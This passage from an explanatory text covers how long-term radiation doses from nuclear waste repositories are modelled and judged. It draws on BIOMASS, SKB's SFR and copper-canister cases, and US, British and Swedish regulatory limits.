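The group therefore proposed a standard method instead of a standard model. The IAEA developed it in the Biosphere Modelling and Assessment (BIOMASS) project, which ran from 1996 to 2001, and published the result in 2003. The 2025 edition keeps the structure and links biosphere modelling more closely to the site study and the rest of the safety assessment.

An assessor who follows BIOMASS first writes down the context of the assessment. The context covers the assessment's purpose, the quantities to calculate, the treatment of uncertainty, the repository and site, the way radionuclides enter the biosphere, the period of interest and the assumptions about society. A rough calculation to test an early idea needs much less detail than a licence application. Lindborg and colleagues say that a good statement of context should prevent "endless speculation" about matters such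 as future human actions. A change in one part of the context can affect the others. Lindborg and colleagues cite Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the regulatory period for a proposed repository grew from 10,000 years to a million and raised new questions for the assessors.

The assessor then identifies the biospheres to model and justifies the choice. If the law prescribes one, such as today's conditions for the whole period, the assessor only has to describe it. Otherwise, each biosphere has to fit the climate and landscape of its scenario. The assessor writes a narrative of how the surface may develop, and turns it into a description of soils, water bodies, living things and the people exposed. The assessor uses checklists of features, events and processes to help show that nothing important is missing, and records why each item was included or left out.

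The assessor then draws up a conceptual model of how radionuclides move between soil, water, plants, animals and people, writes equations for it, chooses the data, and tests the computer program. The assessor also decides whether the concentrations need to vary with time. If a release lasts much longer than a radionuclide stays in the soil, the assessor can calculate the steady concentration at which gains equal losses. If the release is short or the landscape is changing quickly, the soil may never reach that state, and the assessor has to calculate how the concentration changes over time. The results may lead the assessor back to an earlier step.

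BIOMASS leaves the assessor to decide how complicated the model should be. The IAEA warns that a very simple model, perhaps with a single route from the water to the person, may leave out something important. But a detailed model of today's landscape is hard to defend when the assessor runs it forward for 100,000 years. The right level of detail depends on the purpose of the assessment, and two competent teams could choose different levels for the same purpose.

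SKB's *Post-closure safety for SFR, the final repository for short-lived radioactive waste* (2023) provides a worked example. SKB is the company responsible for disposing of Sweden's nuclear waste, and SFR is its repository at Forsmark for low- and intermediate-level waste. The land there is rising out of the sea. SKB combined a map of ground heights with simulated groundwater paths from the repository, and found that most of a release would probably reach the surface in a gently sloping area to the north. It then calculated doses there for hunter-gatherers, two kinds of farmers and households with a garden plot.

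The highest dose in SKB's base case was 0.0056 mSv a year, around the year 7000, to people who drain a mire and farm the peat. Their dose is the highest because radionuclides could have built up in the peat for a long time before anyone ate food grown on it. An assessor who modelled only a drinking-water well would have missed this route. In a colder climate, the dose during frozen periods is at least ten times lower, mainly because people cannot farm or take water from wells.

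The site-specific approach makes it harder to use calculated doses to compare the barriers at different sites. Lindborg and colleagues recall that assessors once treated the biosphere model as a "measuring stick", whose only purpose was to convert releases into doses. Using the same model for every site makes the doses easier to compare. With site-specific models, if one site has a peat bog above it and another has a fast river, part of the difference between their doses comes from the bog and the river. That part may be real and worth knowing, but it doesn't show which site has the better barriers.

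### How new plant data halved a dose

SKB's assessment includes a real example similar to the change of well. Chlorine-36 is a long-lived radionuclide that moves easily with water. When SKB updated the parameters for plants, the calculated dose from chlorine-36 fell to half that in its previous assessment. With the new values, less chlorine builds up in the peat, which SKB considers consistent with what it knows about how chlorine circulates at the site.

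As in the iodine example, the dose changed without any change to the repository. There, reducing the water in the well from 10,000 to 1,000 cubic metres replaced one assumption with another, and neither volume is more correct. SKB, by contrast, revised its plant parameters on evidence, so the new figure should be a better estimate of what chlorine would do in a mire of that kind. Even so, somebody who compared the old and new doses might conclude that SKB had improved the barriers.

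Most of SKB's revisions to the model and data had small effects. Together, they changed the highest dose by less than a factor of two for about 80 per cent of the radionuclides. For a few, the dose changed much more. SKB divided the loose material above the bedrock into finer layers in the model, which increased the amount that the deeper layers hold back. This may reduce the dose from some radionuclides, such as technetium-99, by up to a factor of ten, even though it changes only how finely the model represents the ground, not the repository or the habits of future people.

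### Leaving out the probability of drilling

Somebody might drill into a repository after people have forgotten it. The ICRP deals mainly with accidental intrusion, because it considers people who break in knowingly to be primarily responsible for what happens to them.

To include accidental drilling in the total risk, an assessor would need its probability. In the draft, Weiss and colleagues argue that "no scientific basis exists for predicting the nature or probability of future human actions", so they exclude such probabilities from any calculation that a regulator will compare with a dose or risk constraint.

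One objection is that nobody can predict future diets either, yet assessors adopt today's diets as a convention. They could equally count the boreholes that companies drilled in the region over the past century and assume that the rate continues.

The two conventions are not equally safe. Human bodies limit how much people can eat and drink, but nothing similar limits how often they drill, which depends on what they want from the ground and what machines they have. The result would also depend heavily on the assumed drilling rate, which nobody can measure. Suppose drilling into the waste would give a worker 50 mSv. At 5.7 per cent per sievert, that dose carries a risk of about 2.9 in 1,000. If the worker had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident in a given year, the yearly risk would be 2.9 in a million, which is below the risk constraint of 10 in a million. With a chance of 1 in 100, it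 would be 29 in a million, nearly three times the constraint.

Leaving the probability out also has a drawback, because the figure that the regulator compares with the constraint then omits what may be the largest dose anyone could receive from the repository. Assessors deal with this separately through stylised cases, which are simple, fixed stories, such as a crew drilling through a container with today's equipment and handling the core. They assume that the intrusion happens and calculate the consequences, without claiming to know how likely it is.

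Weiss and colleagues want decision-makers to use these cases to judge how resilient the repository is. For instance, an assessor could examine whether a borehole would release the contents of one container or open a path for water through a whole tunnel. Designers may be able to reduce the damage in the second case by sealing sections of the tunnel off from each other. They can do less to protect the driller, who has already bypassed most of the barriers, so it is better to make drilling less likely by placing the waste deep and away from valuable minerals, and by keeping records.

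British authorities separate intrusion in a similar way. The NDA treats accidental intrusion as a variant scenario, apart from the expected evolution of the repository. The Health Protection Agency's *Radiological Protection Objectives for the Land-based Disposal of Solid Radioactive Wastes* covers intrusion in its own section, after the one on other processes and events that affect a facility.

Depth makes a large difference to the likelihood of accidental intrusion. In the British guidance used by Oatway, Anderson and Mobbs in *Development of Stylised Inadvertent Intrusion Scenarios for a Purpose-built Near-surface Disposal Site*, regulators consider intrusion into a near-surface site inevitable, but its timing and nature impossible to predict. They therefore ask for stylised scenarios rather than a forecast, even though they are sure that someone will dig.

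### Flattering habits, stacked pessimism and spare digits

An assessor who wants a low dose can get one without changing how the repository is modeled. In the iodine example, the assessor could assume that people drink from a large river instead of a well, or average the dose over a whole town when only a few farms use the contaminated water. Each assumption might sound reasonable, and a wide area can be the right choice, because people rarely get all their food from the spot where a release reaches the surface. The best protection against abuse is to calculate doses for several ways of life, report the highest, and explain the choice of groups before anyone knows the results. If SKB had considered only hunter-gatherers, it would have missed the farmers on the drained mire.

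Too much caution causes a different problem. Suppose that, to be safe, the assessor doubles the release of iodine, halves the water in the well and doubles the amount that people drink. None of these changes is extreme, but together they multiply the dose by eight, from 0.0066 to 0.053 mSv a year. Five such changes would multiply it by 32, to 0.21 mSv a year. The figure would then represent neither a situation that the assessor thinks likely nor the worst case.

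The IAEA points out that combining cautious assumptions can distort a choice between sites or designs, because assessors are unlikely to be equally cautious about each. They use realistic values for an option with plenty of measurements and pessimistic values for a less familiar one, which then looks worse than it is. The IAEA suggests keeping a best-estimate calculation beside the cautious one for reference.

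The cautious value isn't always obvious. A higher K_d slows a radionuclide on its way to the soil but also keeps it there longer once it arrives. The concentration in the soil could go up or down, and the assessor may have to run the calculation to find out.

Assuming greater uncertainty can also make a repository look safer, an effect the IAEA calls risk dilution. Suppose that in every possible future one group of people receives 0.5 mSv a year for 1,000 years, but nobody knows when in the next 100,000 years this will happen. Averaged over all the futures, the dose at any given date is only 0.005 mSv a year. If the assessor knew even less and the episode could happen at any time in the next 200,000 years, the average would fall to 0.0025 mSv a year. The average is the correct expected dose for people alive at a particular date, but it hides the fact that somebody receives 0.5 mSv a year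 in every future. An assessor can avoid this by finding the peak dose in each simulated future and then averaging the peaks. SKB checked how uncertain timing affected its own averages and found that it was unlikely to bias them much.

Finally, a computer will print more digits than the inputs can support. SKB gives its highest dose as 5.6 microsieverts. Molybdenum-93 and carbon-14 contribute most to the dose until about the time of that peak. According to SKB, uncertainty in the properties of soils, plants and animals alone spreads the molybdenum-93 dose over a factor of 30 and the carbon-14 dose over a factor of 3. For nickel-59, which matters most towards the end of the period, the spread is more than a factor of 100. The second digit in 5.6 helps someone rerunning the model check that it gives the same answer, but it carries no information about the dose to a farmer in the year 7000. For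 that dose, the inputs can support only "a few microsieverts, under these assumptions".

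## Using calculated doses to compare designs and test barriers

A calculated dose of a few microsieverts applies only under the assumptions used, but it becomes more useful when assessors change one assumption and recalculate. They use the difference between the two doses to choose between designs and to find out how much a repository depends on each barrier.

### Robust barriers, systems and assessments

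The assessor first calculates doses for a base case, in which the repository develops as it probably will, then changes one feature, runs the models again and compares the results. The change may be small, such as concrete cracking a few thousand years early. In a what-if scenario, the assessor assumes that a barrier has failed completely, even if no one can think of a cause.

The IAEA wants operators to keep working on a barrier even if a what-if scenario gives a low dose without it. If an operator left the container out of the calculation, found a tolerable dose and then bought cheaper containers, it would use up the safety margin that the calculation had revealed.

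Assessors apply the word "robust" to a component, to a whole repository and to the assessment itself. A component is robust if it keeps working through any disturbance people can reasonably expect. Designers can achieve this by making a container wall thicker than necessary, or by avoiding sites prone to floods and earthquakes.

The system's robustness also depends on how its components interact. Even if each barrier is strong, the system is weak if one event would break them all. The IAEA therefore asks for evidence that each barrier is robust and that losing any one safety function would not have unacceptable consequences. It also asks for proven engineering and protection that needs no upkeep.

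A safety assessment is robust if its results change little when the assessor varies the scenarios, models and data. This robustness is a property of the calculation and does not necessarily reflect the quality of the repository. The calculated dose from a good repository may vary widely with assumptions about soil, while the dose from a poor one may stay steady because the model leaves out the process that would damage the repository. Design also affects this kind of robustness, because the behaviour of some materials is easier to predict than that of others.

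### SKB's cases for the SFR repository

SFR, the Swedish repository at Forsmark, lies beneath the Baltic Sea, with about 60 metres of rock above its older part and 120 metres above a planned extension. It opened in 1988, and SKB expects to close it around 2075. Most of the radioactivity is short-lived. The waste's radiotoxicity, a measure of the hazard if people swallowed it, falls to about 2.5 per cent of its initial value within 1,000 years.

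The most hazardous waste goes into two concrete-lined vaults and a concrete silo surrounded by bentonite, a clay that swells in water. The concrete and clay slow the flow of water through the waste. They also hold back radionuclides that stick to them, an effect called sorption.

SKB calculated doses over 100,000 years. For nearly every case, it ran the models 1,000 times with inputs drawn from probability distributions and reported the mean dose. The doses are in microsieverts (µSv), or thousandths of a millisievert.

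The main scenario has three climate cases. In the base case, today's climate continues, and the land above the repository becomes fit for farming soon after the year 3000. In the warm case, higher seas delay this by 3,500 years, and more molybdenum-93 decays before anyone can farm there. In the cold case, the ground freezes twice during the last 50,000 years of the assessment.

The less probable scenarios cover an ice sheet, faster decay of the concrete, an earthquake, and extra complexing agents, which are organic molecules that bind to metals such as nickel and keep them dissolved. These molecules come from detergents and from cellulose breaking down in the waste. SKB also calculated doses for what-if scenarios, which it calls residual scenarios. They include losing the barriers in the repository or the rock, and abandoning the repository without sealing it.

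| Group | Case | Highest annual dose | Timing or main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Base case | 5.6 µSv | Around the year 7000; molybdenum-93 and carbon-14 |
| Main | Warm climate | Slightly below the base case | Less molybdenum-93 after a longer period under the sea |
| Main | Cold climate | 5.6 µSv | Around 7000, before the ground freezes |
| Less probable | Ice sheet | 5.6 µSv | Around 7000; a lower, later peak between about 80,000 and 90,000 |
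| Less probable | More complexing agents | Close to the base case | Around 7000; nickel-59 dominates after 20,000 |
| Less probable | Faster concrete decay | About 8 µSv | Above the base case throughout |
| Less probable | Earthquake at closure | 41 µSv from the silo | Nickel-59 |
| What-if | No sorption in the repository | About 10 times the base case | Around 30,000; nickel-59 |
| What-if | No barriers to water flow in the repository | About 10 times the base case | Around 3500; molybdenum-93 |
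| What-if | No sorption, or no retention at all, in the rock | About 2 times the base case | Uranium from the low-level waste vaults |
| What-if | Unsealed repository | 14,300 µSv | 100 years after abandonment; caesium-137 |

The earthquake figure is deliberately pessimistic. SKB assumed that the earthquake would break the silo's concrete, remove all sorption in the silo and leave almost no retention in the rock. All the nickel-59 then leaves the silo, whereas in the base case more than 99 per cent stays there or decays. The peak dose from the silo rises from 2.4 to 41 µSv, about seventeenfold.

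SKB calculated a total risk by weighting the main and less probable scenarios by their probabilities. It gave the ice sheet, the complexing agents and the faster concrete decay a probability of 0.1 each, though it thinks the real values are lower. The earthquake's probability builds up to 0.1 by the end of the 100,000 years.

The total peaks in the year 6900 at a yearly risk of 4.4 in ten million. The base case alone would give about 4.1 in ten million, using the 7.3 per cent per sievert that Swedish regulations prescribe. Most of the difference comes from the concrete case, as a rough sum shows:

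0.9 × 5.6 + 0.1 × 8.4 = 5.9 µSv

5.9 × 10⁻⁶ Sv × 0.073 per Sv = 4.3 × 10⁻⁷

The what-if scenarios do not enter the total. SKB calculates them regardless of how likely they are, to find out what each barrier contributes.

### What the peak dose leaves out

Removing sorption and removing the barriers to flow both raise the peak dose about tenfold, but the peaks come at different times and from different radionuclides. Without the flow barriers, water carries molybdenum-93 out early, before much of it has decayed. Without sorption, the main contributor is nickel-59, which lasts far longer, and the peak comes some 26,000 years later. An engineer would try to lower the early dose by making the concrete less permeable, but keeping complexing agents out of the waste would do more to lower the late dose.

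SKB already limits these agents in its rules for accepting waste. A tenfold loss of sorption for the affected elements raises the nickel-59 dose for tens of thousands of years, but it barely changes the highest dose, because the agents don't affect molybdenum-93 or carbon-14. Somebody who looked only at the highest dose might therefore see no reason for the limits.

The peak dose for the whole repository can also hide an improvement to one part of it. SKB plans to cast a new concrete structure around the old one in the 1BMA vault. Without this work, the vault's contribution to the dose would roughly double, but the total would rise by only about 5 per cent. Whether a decision-maker judges the repair to be worth its cost depends partly on which figure they look at.

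The contents of a repository can affect the calculated dose more than a barrier does. When SKB assumed that reactors would use fuel spacers made of a molybdenum alloy for longer than planned, the highest dose almost tripled. That was a larger increase than when it assumed no retention in the rock. The comparison probably understates what the rock contributes, because SKB had already made cautious assumptions about it in the base case.

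SKB concludes that safety does not depend unduly on any single barrier, and the results partly support this. Losing one function of the engineered barriers raises the dose only about tenfold, but that brings it to about four times the 14 µSv that corresponds to the Swedish risk criterion. SKB describes the doses in its barrier-failure cases as being of the same order of magnitude as that level. The exception is the unsealed repository, where the dose is about a thousand times that level. SKB cites this case as evidence that proper closure matters.

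Removing one barrier at a time can also hide the value of barriers that back each other up. Suppose the concrete or the clay alone could limit a release to 1 unit, but with neither in place the release would be 1,000 units. If the assessor removes each in turn, the calculated release stays at 1 unit both times, and neither barrier seems to matter. Only a calculation without either barrier would show that together they reduce the release by a factor of 1,000.

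SKB considered combinations of its less probable scenarios and left them out of the total because they would add little. It multiplied their probabilities, so two scenarios with a probability of 0.1 each would have a combined probability of 0.01. Multiplying is correct only if the scenarios are independent. SKB's explanation for cracked concrete includes poor quality control during construction, which could damage more than one structure.

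A single event can also weaken several barriers at once. SKB lists eleven safety functions, such as limiting water flow and holding radionuclides by sorption. An ice sheet would impair five of them and an earthquake four. These scenarios test the system more severely than removing one function does, although the ice sheet would arrive so late that much of the radioactivity would be gone.

SKB also tested how robust the assessment was by changing uncertain assumptions about the surroundings. When it assumed the site stayed under the sea for up to 20,000 years, the highest dose fell by more than half. When it assumed the whole release went into the best fifth of the farmland, the dose roughly doubled. The result is fairly robust to these particular changes.

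### When a ranking survives ignorance of the future

The dose from a repository is a sum over the radionuclides that reach the surface:

D = Σ_i r_i × b_i

Here r_i is the yearly release of radionuclide i from the rock, and b_i is its biosphere factor, the dose to the representative person per unit released. The biosphere factors contain all the assumptions about wells, crops and diets. The releases depend on the waste, the barriers and the rock.

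Suppose that designs A and B release the same mix of radionuclides, but A releases k times as much of each. Then

D_A / D_B = (Σ_i k × r_i × b_i) / (Σ_i r_i × b_i) = k

The biosphere factors cancel, so if k is one half, design A gives half the dose of design B regardless of what people eat in 50,000 years. The only thing the assessor needs to know about the future surface is that it would be the same for both designs.

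When the mixes differ, the factors no longer cancel and the ranking can reverse. Suppose that A releases 10 units of nuclide 1 and 1 unit of nuclide 2, while B releases 4 and 3 units. With a biosphere factor of 1 for both nuclides, B looks better:

A: 10 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 11

B: 4 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 7

If one unit of nuclide 2 gives five times as much dose as one unit of nuclide 1, A looks better:

A: 10 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 15

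B: 4 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 19

The designs tie when nuclide 2 counts three times as much as nuclide 1, since both then score 13. To rank them, the assessor needs to know only whether the true ratio is above or below 3. If soil and plant data put it between 10 and 100, the ranking holds even though the ratio is uncertain by a factor of ten. A range of 1 to 10 would not settle the ranking, because it includes 3.

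A ranking can also hold when two designs release different mixes of radionuclides. If design A releases less of every radionuclide than design B, A gives the lower dose for any set of biosphere factors. The repair of vault 1BMA nearly meets this condition, because without it the vault would release more carbon-14, molybdenum-93 and iodine-129. Better data on crops could change the estimated benefit but are unlikely to show that the repair is harmful.

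SKB's two tenfold increases are harder to compare with each other, because molybdenum-93 dominates one and nickel-59 the other, and both nuclides have very uncertain biosphere factors. The results show that sorption and the flow barriers both matter a good deal, but not that they matter equally.

The releases must also reach the surface at the same time and place, because a biosphere factor changes as the landscape does. While the sea covers SFR, a release gives people very little dose. SKB found that if everything left the repository 1,000 years later, doses would be higher for the first few centuries after the year 3000. A better barrier that caused this delay would hold back part of the release until people were farming the area. By the time of the peak dose, around the year 7000, the delay made no difference or lowered the dose slightly.

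### Processes that the model leaves out

Cancelling the biosphere factors does not remove errors in the calculated releases, and the most serious scientific objection to these comparisons concerns the models used to calculate those releases. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. Verifying a model means demonstrating that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof, where nothing outside the stated terms can affect the result.

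Models of groundwater and rock are open because they always depend on things the modeller only partly knows. A model may need one permeability value for a block of rock tens of metres across, but geologists usually measure much smaller volumes and have no certain way to scale up. Modellers fill other gaps with assumptions. Many assume, for example, that minerals and water have reached chemical equilibrium, because nobody has measured how fast they react.

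A model that matches observations may still be wrong, because different models can produce the same output and two errors in one model can cancel out. A model that fits the past may also fail later. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five cases in which hydrologists went back to check a model's forecasts, and none of the five had been accurate. They write that such forecasts generally fail because the modellers had the wrong concept of the system or did not foresee a change in conditions.

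Oreskes and colleagues still recommend what-if calculations for finding out which parts of a system need more study and data. They object to calling a model "validated" and presenting its output as knowledge of the real site. Their position is close to the ICRP's view that a far-future dose is an indicator.

But the argument also limits what an assessor can conclude from a robustness test, because varying the inputs tests only the processes in the model. If the model leaves out a process, every run will leave it out, and the narrow spread of results may look like robustness. The ranking of two designs can also be wrong if the missing process affects one of them more than the other.

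### The dispute over copper in oxygen-free water

Sweden has had a long dispute about such a process in a separate repository for spent nuclear fuel, also planned for Forsmark. SKB intends to put the fuel in copper canisters with cast-iron inserts and surround the canisters with bentonite in tunnels about 500 metres down. According to Hedin, Johansson and Lilja (2017) of SKB, the company chose copper because established science held that it corrodes only very slightly in pure water without oxygen.

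A small group of researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm challenged this in 2007 and 2009. Their experiments suggested that copper can take oxygen from water and release hydrogen. SKB's safety assessment did not include this reaction. It assumed that corrosion would depend only on sulphide once the oxygen left in the repository after closure was gone, and estimated the damage from the amount of sulphide that could reach the copper. *Corrosion of copper canister* (2012), a technical note published by the Swedish radiation safety regulator, SSM, calls this model too simple because copper also reacts with water, especially where the groundwater contains chloride.

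An example with invented numbers shows why varying the inputs would not have revealed the problem. Suppose sulphide removes 1 micrometre of copper every 1,000 years from a wall 5 centimetres thick. After a million years, the wall has lost 1 millimetre. With ten times as much sulphide, the wall loses 1 centimetre and still holds. But if a reaction with water also removes 1 micrometre a year, the rate in the earlier corrosion example, the wall lasts only about 50,000 years. The assessor could not have got that result with any sulphide value in their range.

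The dispute was over whether such a reaction happens fast enough to matter, and the evidence was hard to interpret. The researchers inferred corrosion from the presence of hydrogen, but the hydrogen could also have been in the metal beforehand. Szakálos and Leygraf (2017) told the court that trapped hydrogen would have no thermodynamic reason to leave the copper, and that the copper contained more hydrogen after exposure to water. They also quoted a study published by the regulator, in which R. Becker and H.-P. Hermansson found the original experiments much harder to repeat than they had expected. This weakens both sides, because when an experiment is hard to repeat, neither its original result nor a failure to reproduce it is good evidence about whether the reaction occurs.

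In January 2018, the regulator and the Land and Environment Court gave the government different advice. The regulator recommended a licence, while the court asked for more documentation on the canisters, according to SKB's *Two statements on the Spent Fuel Repository*. SKB's *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process* reports that the court approved the site, the rock and the clay. In it, SKB's managing director conceded that the company had not fully answered the questions.

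SKB (2019) responded to the five canister issues the court had raised, including corrosion in oxygen-free water and pitting by sulphide. The regulator obtained an outside review, published as Scully and Hicks (2019), *SSM's external experts' reviews of SKB's report on supplementary information*. The court later granted the permit, as Seed Daily reported. The permit means that the court found the remaining uncertainty acceptable, but it doesn't settle the chemistry.

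### How well the replies answer the objection

Defenders of these assessments can point to outside review, natural analogues and independent barriers. In the copper dispute, review worked in one respect, because SKB's assumptions were open to inspection and researchers outside the company could identify a reaction missing from the model and test for it. Strömberg, Calota and colleagues describe how concerns raised in court hearings, in national consultations and by the government centred on the canisters. They argue that a regulator should consider such views as well as the applicant's information. But reviewers can raise only processes that somebody has thought of, and the copper dispute lasted more than a decade even though the reaction had been identified.

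Natural analogues are old natural systems that resemble part of a repository. Native copper has survived in some rocks for many millions of years, far longer than any laboratory experiment could run. However, geologists mostly find the copper that survived, because any that corroded away has left little trace. The water around a natural deposit may also contain different amounts of sulphide or chloride from the water at Forsmark. Oreskes and colleagues count analogues as confirmation, along with laboratory and field tests. Confirmation makes a model more credible, particularly when it comes from many different kinds of observation, but it can never prove the model correct.

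Independent barriers are the strongest reply to this objection, because an assessor can test them without knowing what might go wrong. A what-if scenario that removes the canisters covers their failure from sulphide, oxygen-free water or a reaction that nobody has discovered yet. The assessor only has to calculate how well the clay and rock protect people without them. This works if the unknown process doesn't also damage the clay and rock, and if the models of those barriers are sound, though the same objection applies to those models.

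A what-if scenario doesn't supply the probability that the barrier will fail, but a choice between designs may need only a rough idea of it. Suppose that design C gives 0.001 mSv a year if its containers last and 0.5 mSv if they fail early. Design D gives 0.01 mSv if its containers last and 0.05 mSv if they fail. C is ten times better in the base case and ten times worse in the what-if scenario. If early failure is equally likely for both designs, their probability-weighted doses are equal when that probability is about 2 per cent:

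C: 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.011 mSv

D: 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.011 mSv

C is the better choice if the probability is below 2 per cent, and D is better if it is higher. Specialists who disagree about how fast copper corrodes might still agree on whether the probability is above or below 2 per cent. If they do not, the calculated doses cannot settle the choice.

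## Judging a calculated dose against a regulatory limit

To license a repository, a regulator has to compare the calculated dose with a fixed limit, so the absolute size of the dose matters as well as its ratio to the dose from another design. This is awkward for a regulator who has said that the dose isn't a prediction. A licence may depend on whether the calculated dose is 0.9 or 1.1 mSv a year, even though nobody expects a real person to receive either dose.

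### What a pass or a failure means

If the calculated dose is an indicator, a pass means that the repository, as assessors understand it today, keeps the dose below the limit for a hypothetical person in an assumed environment. A failure means that the applicant hasn't shown this. The cause may be a poor site, weak containers or a series of pessimistic assumptions. If the dose were a prediction, a pass would mean that nobody will receive more than the limit.

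In its 2009 advice, Britain's Health Protection Agency (HPA), which advised the government but did not license repositories, recommended a risk constraint of 1 in 100,000 a year, the same as the ICRP's. An applicant who stays below the constraint must still show that the design reduces the risk as far as is reasonable. If the calculated risk exceeds the constraint, the application isn't automatically rejected, and the applicant can re-examine the uncertainties, check whether the calculation was too cautious, or support the case with other evidence. HPA wanted regulators to apply the constraint more flexibly the further ahead a calculation goes, and to drop numerical criteria after about a million years.

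A risk calculation usually gives a range, so someone has to choose which value to compare with the constraint. HPA pointed to a central value, which represents the likely risk, and to a high percentile such as the 95th, which gives some assurance against unacceptable risks. If the central value were 4 in a million and the 95th percentile 30 in a million, the repository would meet the constraint on its central value but exceed it at the 95th percentile. HPA wanted "a reasonable level of assurance" but did not say which value to use.

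The agencies that authorise disposal in Britain had taken a similar position in 1996. Their guidance, as HPA describes it, set a risk target of 1 in a million a year, but a facility that just missed the target might still be acceptable if it met the other requirements.

HPA consulted on its advice in 2008. *Response to Comments Received during the Consultation on Proposed HPA Advice* (Jones, Mobbs and Anderson, 2009) records the objection that people could mistake a "risk constraint" for a regulatory limit, and that the term suggests assessors can estimate the risk precisely. People at a workshop discussed whether the assessments were reliable enough to test compliance. HPA kept the term because specialists had used it for years, and because it wanted future generations to have the protection that constraints give people today. It added a passage saying that comparing a calculated risk with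 the constraint needs judgement.

This deals with the worry about the name better than the worry about precision. On precision, HPA replied that the calculated risk is only one factor in judging a facility. But it accepted the point elsewhere in the consultation. It decided against separate constraints for a facility and a whole site because it thought that setting two constraints that differed by a factor of about two implied too much precision. By the same reasoning, a calculated risk of half the constraint isn't clearly different from the constraint itself.

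### The United States: a firm limit that loosens after 10,000 years

In 1992 Congress told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write radiation standards for a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and to base them on the findings of the National Academy of Sciences (NAS). EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) contains the current limits and describes the dispute that led to them.

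NAS reported in 1995 that it had found no scientific basis for ending the limit at 10,000 years or at any other time. The rock at Yucca Mountain is stable enough to assess for about a million years, and some important exposures might come only after several hundred thousand years. NAS therefore recommended testing compliance at the time of greatest risk. It also warned against reading the results as accurate predictions of how the repository will behave. It left EPA to decide what level of risk is acceptable, which it considered a policy question.

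In 2001 EPA nevertheless set a limit of 0.15 mSv a year that applied for only 10,000 years, mainly because uncertainty grows after that. The Department of Energy, which would build the repository, had to calculate doses up to the peak and publish them in its environmental impact statement, but only doses in the first 10,000 years counted toward compliance. The State of Nevada, the Natural Resources Defense Council and others sued EPA.

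In July 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off because Congress had instructed EPA to set standards consistent with the NAS recommendation, and EPA had departed from it. As EPA points out on its website, the court did not rule that the standards were too weak. It also did not find that a dose calculated for 500,000 years ahead is reliable.

In 2005, EPA then proposed keeping the limit of 0.15 mSv a year for the first 10,000 years and allowing 3.5 mSv a year from then until a million years. The second figure was the difference between its estimates of natural background radiation in Colorado and in Amargosa Valley, the community whose residents EPA uses as its model for the exposed person. Most people who commented on the figure opposed it, arguing that it was far above any earlier standard and unfair to future generations. EPA also found the background radiation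 hard to estimate, because indoor radon made up the largest share and about 90 per cent of Amargosa Valley's residents lived in mobile homes.

In the final rule, EPA lowered the later limit to 1 mSv a year, the ICRP's general limit for public exposure. Under the proposal, regulators would have compared the limit with the median of the calculated doses after 10,000 years, but the final rule uses the mean throughout. Suppose five runs of a model gave 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 9 mSv. The median is 0.3 mSv and the mean is 2 mSv, so these results would have passed under the proposal but would fail under the final rule.

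EPA accepts the international view that doses calculated for many tens to hundreds of thousands of years ahead are "qualitative indicators of disposal system performance". It also says its job was to set a compliance level, "not a soft target or reference level". It allowed for the uncertainty in these doses by choosing a higher limit, rather than by applying the limit less strictly as other countries do.

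To estimate how fast the uncertainty grows, EPA's analysts built a simplified model of the site. They chose the number of failed waste packages that would give a mean dose of 0.15 mSv a year at 10,000 years, then ran the model to the time of peak dose with no further package failures. The spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the doses widened about a hundredfold. All of this growth came from the natural part of the system, although EPA considers the failure of the packages and other engineered barriers the largest source of uncertainty. A model that also varied the failures would probably show a wider spread.

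The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether to license the repository, and its *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009) brought EPA's limits into its licensing rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, those limits were the federal government's first attempt to regulate public health as far as a million years ahead. The Commission must have a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will comply, and must examine the data, models and assumptions even if the mean dose is far below the limit. The licensing proceeding stopped before the Commission reached a decision, so nobody knows how it would have treated a mean dose close to 1 mSv.

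### Sweden: one criterion, read differently over time

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM, 2009) limits the yearly risk of harm to 1 in a million for a representative person in the most exposed group. That corresponds to about 0.014 mSv a year, roughly a twentieth of the ICRP's dose constraint. If the exposed group consists of only a few people, such as a family with its own well, SSM accepts a highest individual risk of 1 in 100,000, or about 0.14 mSv a year. How large an assessor decides the group is can therefore change the limit tenfold.

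SSM says that the most exposed group cannot be described unambiguously, and that assessors should regard the group as a way of measuring how well the repository protects people. The criterion stays the same over time, but how assessors should use it changes. For the first thousand years, they should analyse the repository and its surroundings in detail, using measurements and known trends. After that, they work with several possible courses of development and should increasingly treat the result as an illustration of the repository's protective capability "given certain assumptions".

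For spent fuel, the risk analysis has to cover about 100,000 years, roughly one cycle of ice ages, and should continue for as long as it helps to improve the repository, up to a million years. Beyond 100,000 years, SSM calls a strict comparison with the criterion "not meaningful". Assessors should discuss the calculated risk together with other evidence, such as the condition of the barriers and the flow of radionuclides. If the calculated risk exceeds the criterion, they have to explain why and report possible ways to improve the repository. SSM doesn't say how large an excess would lead it to reject an application.

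SSM also limits the use of averages in two ways. The repository has to meet the criterion in each assumed future climate separately, so an applicant can't offset a bad result in one climate with good results in others. SSM also addresses risk dilution, in which an average over 100,000 years hides the harm that a major earthquake would do to one generation. In such cases, the assessor should also calculate the risk to the people who live after the event.

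These rules remain in force with amendments. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority still lists the regulation on its website, and the consolidated Swedish text cites the 2018 Radiation Protection Act, which is newer than the English translation. A companion regulation, available on lagen.nu, requires the safety analysis to cover as long as the barriers have to work, and at least 10,000 years.

The strict comparison applies to all of SKB's assessment of the SFR repository, because SSM limits the analysis to 100,000 years for waste that is not long-lived. The highest total risk SKB calculated, 4.4 in ten million a year, is less than half the criterion. When the court asked about the copper canisters for spent fuel in 2018, it was examining an input to the calculated risk, not only whether the final figure was below the criterion.

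### Finland: from doses to releases

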